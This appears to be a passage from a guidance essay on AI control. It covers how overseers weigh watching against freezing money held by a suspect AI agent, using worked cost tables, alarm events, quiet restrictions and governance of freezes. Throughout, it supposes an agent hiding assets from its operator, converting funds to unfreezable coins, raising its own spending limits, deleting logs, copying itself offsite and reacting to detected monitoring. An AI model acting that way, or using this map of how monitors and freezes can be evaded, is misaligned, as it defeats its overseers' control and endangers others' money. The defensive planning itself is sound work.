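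The rehearsal should use one of the operator's own accounts, so that the agent doesn't see it, and should be run at a bad time as well as a good one. The prepared team from the earlier example might stop a test payment in 37 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon but need 140 minutes on a Sunday night, because the bank's duty officer has to wake a manager. If exits take 12 hours on average, the chance that one finishes before the freeze is 5% on Tuesday and 18% on Sunday. The agent can choose to act on a Sunday, so overseers should use the 18% figure unless they restrict the account at weekends.

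Preparing a freeze takes little effort and the agent doesn't see it, so watching without preparing one makes sense only when a holding is trivial or nobody can freeze it. Restricting conversion stops the agent from exchanging an asset for one that can't be frozen or clawed back, but lets it keep paying suppliers, so most of the evidence keeps coming. Overseers should use a full freeze when, even with the other options, the harm from another day of watching would outweigh the benefit.

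### Events that end the watch

Overseers should agree beforehand which events would end the watch early, so that whoever is on duty at three in the morning can act without calling a meeting. Such events include the following:

- The agent converts a small sum into a coin that nobody can freeze, which may be a trial of the route.
- It creates a new private key, or opens the file that contains an existing one.
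- An exchange approves an account for it, or it adds a withdrawal address that the overseers don't recognise.
- It tries to change its own payment limits or delete its logs.
- It copies itself to a machine outside the operator's control.
- It asks a helper to send money on, or a cooperative helper stops answering the overseers.

A harmless agent could set off most of these alarms. For example, it might create a key because a new customer pays only in ether. So when the watch ends, any assets that could be moved out quickly should be frozen briefly, and someone who has looked at the evidence should decide the same day what to do next.

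The overseers' own position can also change. If the only person at the bank who knows about the case goes on leave, an exit becomes more likely to succeed even though the agent has done nothing new. The overseers then need to redo the calculation and perhaps impose a restriction until a colleague takes over.

### One agent with four holdings

Suppose monitoring reveals that an agent has gathered $400,000 in four places. Half is in a bank account. Another $120,000 is in USDC, in a wallet the agent opened in its operator's name. The wallet's provider checks each payment against rules the operator can change. A contractor holds $20,000. The remaining $60,000 is in ether at an address only the agent can use, and customers send another $1,000 a day to that address.

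All the inputs in this example are assumed. As before, h is 2 and k is 0.1, but the first day of watching is now worth $5,000 (b₀).

| Holding | Value | Daily chance of an exit (λ) | Chance that an exit beats the freeze (q) | Cost of one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | $200,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | $400 |
| USDC | $120,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $9,600 |
| Contractor | $20,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | $160 |
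| Ether | $60,000, plus $1,000 a day | Already out of reach | Already out of reach | $2,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | | | $12,160 |

Another day of watching costs $12,160 and is worth at most $5,000, so the overseers should act now. The bank account holds half the money but contributes only about 3% of the cost, while the USDC contributes 79%. The USDC has a high q because Circle would probably wait for a legal instruction before freezing the tokens, and the agent could swap them in the meantime, so preventing that swap is the urgent task.

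Working out a separate window for each holding would be a mistake, because the costs add up across the holdings, while the overseers learn the same thing about the agent however many holdings they count. Taken alone, the bank balance would allow 25 days of watching, the contractor's money 34 and the ether nine. Together the three cost $2,560 a day, which allows less than seven days even without counting the USDC.

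They first tell the wallet provider to refuse any exchange of USDC for another coin and any transfer to an address they have not approved. Payments to known suppliers still go through, so the agent will notice the rule only if it tries to break it. If this cuts q to 0.05, the USDC costs $600 a day instead of $9,600.

| What the overseers do | Cost of one more day | Window | Gain over acting at once |
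|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12,160 | none | none |
| Quietly restrict USDC conversion | $3,160 | 4.6 days | about $3,900 |
| Restrict conversion and stop the ether inflow unnoticed | $1,160 | 14.6 days | about $21,500 |
| Do both, but the agent notices | $3,480 | 3.6 days | about $2,600 |
| Freeze the USDC visibly | $3,680 | 3.1 days | about $1,900 |

The last two rows assume that the agent becomes three times as likely to try to move whatever it still can, though three is a guess. A visible freeze protects the USDC completely, but it leaves a shorter window than the quiet restriction because it puts the bank balance and the contractor's money at greater risk. If the agent didn't react at all, the visible freeze would allow a window of 6.7 days and would be the better choice, at least for an agent with no honest use for the USDC.

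Stopping the ether inflow is harder to do quietly. The operator can change the payment address on its website, but an agent that expects $1,000 a day will soon notice that the payments have stopped, and may become more likely to attempt an exit. Stopping the inflow is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of an exit by less than about 2.7. To make the change less noticeable, overseers could move customers to the new address a few at a time, or switch when sales are normally slow.

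The advice to act now is fairly robust to errors in these guesses. Even if information were worth $10,000 a day, twice the estimate, watching without restrictions would not be justified. The agent's daily chance of converting its USDC would have to fall from 5% to about 1.3% before unrestricted watching made sense for even part of a day. The length of the watching window after restrictions are imposed is much more sensitive to the guesses. With only the USDC restriction in place, the window grows from 4.6 days to 11.5 if information is worth twice as much, and disappears if it is worth half as much.

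Suppose that on the fifth day the agent tries to exchange $50 of USDC for ether and the provider refuses. The overseers learn that the agent is interested in this route, but the agent also learns about the rule. If the chance of a serious attempt then rises to 50% a day, the expected loss from the USDC alone is $6,000 a day, even with the restriction. Another day of watching is now worth only about $3,000, so the overseers should freeze.

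### Avoiding a warning to the agent

Most warnings come from ordinary events, such as a failed payment, an unusual question from a bank, or a message from a helper asking what is going on. A stablecoin issuer can also give a public warning, as Tether does when it submits a freeze on the blockchain before confirming it. An agent that works inside a company may also be able to read the company's email, chat or shared calendar. Overseers should plan a freeze somewhere the agent has no access, and phone the bank if they aren't sure which systems the agent can see.

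People who respond to computer break-ins face the same difficulty. In a joint advisory with partner agencies, CISA (2020), the American cybersecurity agency, warned that fixing affected systems too early can let an intruder notice and change tactics. Blocking the intruder's servers can also stop defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing. CISA added that resetting one password may achieve little, because the intruder probably has several. Similarly, freezing the only account that overseers know about can fail because the AI agent may have others.

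The Basel Institute on Governance, which works on recovering stolen assets, tells investigators to secure assets at the outset because they can disappear quickly. But it accepts that investigators may hold back to monitor an asset, or because a freeze in one country would prompt the suspect to move assets in another. In these cases it advises them to coordinate their actions or look for other ways to delay transactions. The quiet restriction on USDC is one way to do this.

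FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommends in its *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) that banks know what they may tell affected customers and when they can release a payment. It also recommends specific training for staff who can suspend payments, and says authorities should be able to get freezing orders without notifying the suspect first.

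#### Freezing everything at once or in turn

If overseers freeze holdings one at a time, the order affects how much they can expect to lose. Suppose they have not yet restricted anything and the agent will try to empty whatever is left as soon as it notices the first freeze. If they start with the bank, they can expect to lose $96,000 of the USDC, compared with $10,000 from the bank if they start with the USDC. In either case, they can also expect to lose $4,000 of the contractor's money. They should therefore start with the holding they would be least likely to freeze in time if they waited, even though a call to the bank is easier to arrange.

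A simultaneous freeze avoids this problem but has to wait for the slowest institution. Suppose the bank and the wallet provider are ready, but the order against the contractor will take another day. Going ahead without the order puts an average of $4,000 at risk, which amounts to $8,000 of damage. Waiting a day costs $10,160 if the USDC is unrestricted, leaving aside the ether, which neither choice affects. The overseers should therefore freeze the bank account and the USDC together, then pursue the contractor. If they have already restricted the USDC, waiting costs only $1,160 a day, so they could wait nearly a week for the order before the cost exceeded $8,000.

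Coordination is slower when the holdings are in different countries. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, says that treaties and networks of asset-recovery agencies have improved cooperation. An overseer at a private company can't join such a network, so it should ask the police early which foreign colleagues they know and how quickly those colleagues reply.

One advantage of freezing is that the agent's reaction is useful evidence of whether it is harmful. A harmless agent that finds its USDC blocked will probably report the problem to its operator, while a harmful one may start emptying its other accounts. Overseers can reasonably run this test if the remaining holdings are small or very easy to freeze. In this example, it would put the $200,000 bank balance at risk.

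### Caps, delays and freezes agreed in advance

If the overseers capped USDC conversion at $1,000 a day and the agent used the whole allowance, the total cost in the example would fall to $4,560 and the window would be only 22 hours. A complete block on conversion works much better, but a cap is more useful where the agent has legitimate reasons to pay people and a block would do real damage.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, recommends enforcing firm limits as close to the wallet as possible. These limits include spending caps, time windows, approved recipients and restrictions on which assets an agent may use. An asset restriction set at the start would have prevented most of the danger from the USDC. The paper leaves questions that take judgement, such as whether a permitted recipient is also appropriate, to people and to software outside the wallet.

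Caps can fail because of ordinary software errors. An agent might get around its cap by handing work to several other agents, each with its own allowance. *Concordat* (2026) describes coordination software that prevents this by taking the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so handing over work could increase the first agent's allowance, and the software kept running after the dollar budget ran out. The next version fixed both errors. An overseer should test whether a cap can be exceeded before relying on it to protect money.

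*AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that agents could raise their own spending limits in 2026 tests by researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale. A cap that the agent can change should not count in the calculation.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) recommends basing the size of an agent's allowance on its model's measured performance, which varied widely. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks in which a seller tried to cheat the agent, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. These results help an operator limit losses from mistakes and fraud, but they are little help in predicting whether an agent will build up a secret reserve. A model that is good at protecting money might also be good at building such a reserve.

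Delaying withdrawals gives overseers time to cancel them after they have begun. A delay protects against a single large transfer better than a cap does, provided somebody reads the alert. If an agent requests a withdrawal at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, a 24-hour delay will have ended 39 hours earlier. Weekend cover would protect this team more than a longer delay on weekdays.

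A freeze agreed in advance is only as reliable as the institution's promise to carry it out. In the example, an agreement that cut the USDC's q from 0.8 to 0.2 would reduce its cost to $2,400 a day, but the window would be only about two hours if nothing else were restricted. The agreement can replace the block on conversion only if it is nearly as dependable. Overseers should arrange both if they can, because a mistake in the wallet's rules is unlikely to coincide with a refusal by the issuer.

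### Loss-of-control plans

Governments and researchers have begun to plan for a loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. For the money an AI holds, the daily cost of watching can serve as one such threshold. They advise setting escalation rules in advance and practising them regularly, and this advice also applies to a freeze.

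Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures prepared in advance that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. For an AI that works against human control, he recommends escalating in considered steps. Someone with the proper authority approves each step, which stays in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

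Overseers of a flagged agent usually can't tell which case they have, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to. For money, it seems better to decide by how much damage a mistake would do. Software can block a conversion within a second, and a person can allow it an hour later with little harm done. A person should decide whether to freeze an account that pays 40 employees. Gruetzemacher similarly considers automatic measures generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, where a false alarm would be catastrophic.

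His targets for containment are data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He doesn't include money, although he notes that a rogue AI may control financial assets. This is understandable, because he is concerned with catastrophes, and cutting the power stops an agent however rich it is. But nobody would cut a city's power over $400,000. Freezing an agent's money is much less disruptive, so authorities could try it long before any of these measures, and it might stop the agent from buying the computers that would make more drastic action necessary.

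Two of his design rules apply well to payments. The first is that a circuit-breaker should fail safe, which for an agent means that conversions stop if the approval system breaks down. The second is that people should remove the threat before they relax containment. If overseers lift a freeze while a harmful agent still has its keys and exchange accounts, they have only delayed its exit.

Reporting rules work too slowly to stop an agent from swapping its USDC. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of control as an AI evading its creators and acquiring resources to copy itself and gain power. The paper reports that California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible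 disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that swaps $120,000 of USDC may trigger neither rule, and it will have finished before either deadline.

An agent may also go undetected because the evidence is scattered. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in fields including security, investigations and AI safety. They concluded that financial intelligence, such as odd bills or purchases of computing power, could complement other signs of a loss of control, but that no single institution brings all this evidence together. A bank may see an agent's payments and a cloud company may see its servers, but neither may know enough to raise the alarm. *Signals in the Noise* proposes an international monitoring network that is independent of AI developers. Such a network might notice agents that their operators have missed, but someone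 would still need the power to freeze the agents' assets.

### Who should hold the power to freeze

The operator can usually act fastest on accounts in its own name, and it knows best which payments are ordinary. But it may also be earning money from the agent. If a shop's agent brings in $3,000 a day, the manager has a reason to let it run for another week. Familiarity can also delay a freeze, because people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, as Bollinger and colleagues found. The person who can order a freeze should therefore be someone other than the manager whose results depend on the agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

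Giving one public body the power to freeze any agent's money would make a simultaneous freeze much easier. That body would also be an attractive target, because anyone who took it over or misled it could cut off thousands of legitimate businesses in an afternoon. Leaving the decision to individual banks, issuers and custodians avoids this danger, but it leads to more refusals and more chances that the agent is warned. A reasonable compromise is for one office to coordinate the timing while each institution checks the request and remains free to refuse it.

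Under FATF's guidance, authorities may act without a court order in urgent cases, but the measure should be temporary and a court should be able to review it promptly. A similar rule for agents might let an operator or bank stop payments for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The guidance also requires reasonable grounds to suspect a crime such as money laundering. To cover honest earnings, a law for agents would need another ground, such as evidence that the agent was hiding assets from its operator.

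It remains unclear who would do this in an emergency. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has which powers. For cross-border emergencies, Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that international organisations prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for governments to agree. It gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, whose crisis coordination arrangements could extend to financial shocks caused by AI. Such a protocol could settle in advance whom to call in each country, but banks would still act under their own country's laws.

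### Putting right a mistaken freeze

Sooner or later overseers will stop a harmless agent. Its operator, its suppliers and perhaps a contractor whose own account was blocked will then need a quick way to object. FATF calls for a meaningful opportunity to contest a freeze or have it changed. Overseers should give their reasons to a person at the operator, through a channel the agent can't read, because an agent that saw the explanation could learn how to avoid the next investigation.

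Once the overseers accept that the agent is harmless, they should lift every freeze and restriction on the same day, because a forgotten block on one account can cause missed payments for weeks. The operator can then pay overdue wages and invoices first, and the overseers should write to the affected suppliers and customers to say that the delay was not the operator's fault. The overseers should also avoid selling frozen assets while a case is open. FATF allows early sales to preserve value but warns that these sales are irreversible, and a business that needed its tokens may not be able to buy them back at the same price.

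Compensation is harder to arrange. FATF suggests that countries consider protecting banks from liability when they comply with a lawful suspension. This protection makes banks more willing to act at night on incomplete evidence, but a supplier who lost money because of the suspension may then have nobody to sue. Overseers will tend to freeze too early if they pay nothing for their mistakes, and too late if they have to pay for every mistaken freeze but not for the damage when an agent gets away. A fund that operators pay into could compensate the victims without putting the person who makes each decision at financial risk.

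The agent can usually go back to work under low limits for a few days, much as Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a safe mode after an incident. Meanwhile, the operator should decide what to do with the account that caused the alarm. If the agent needs that account, the operator should add it to the assigned accounts and give the monitoring team access. Without that change, the agent's next invoice may set off the same alarm.
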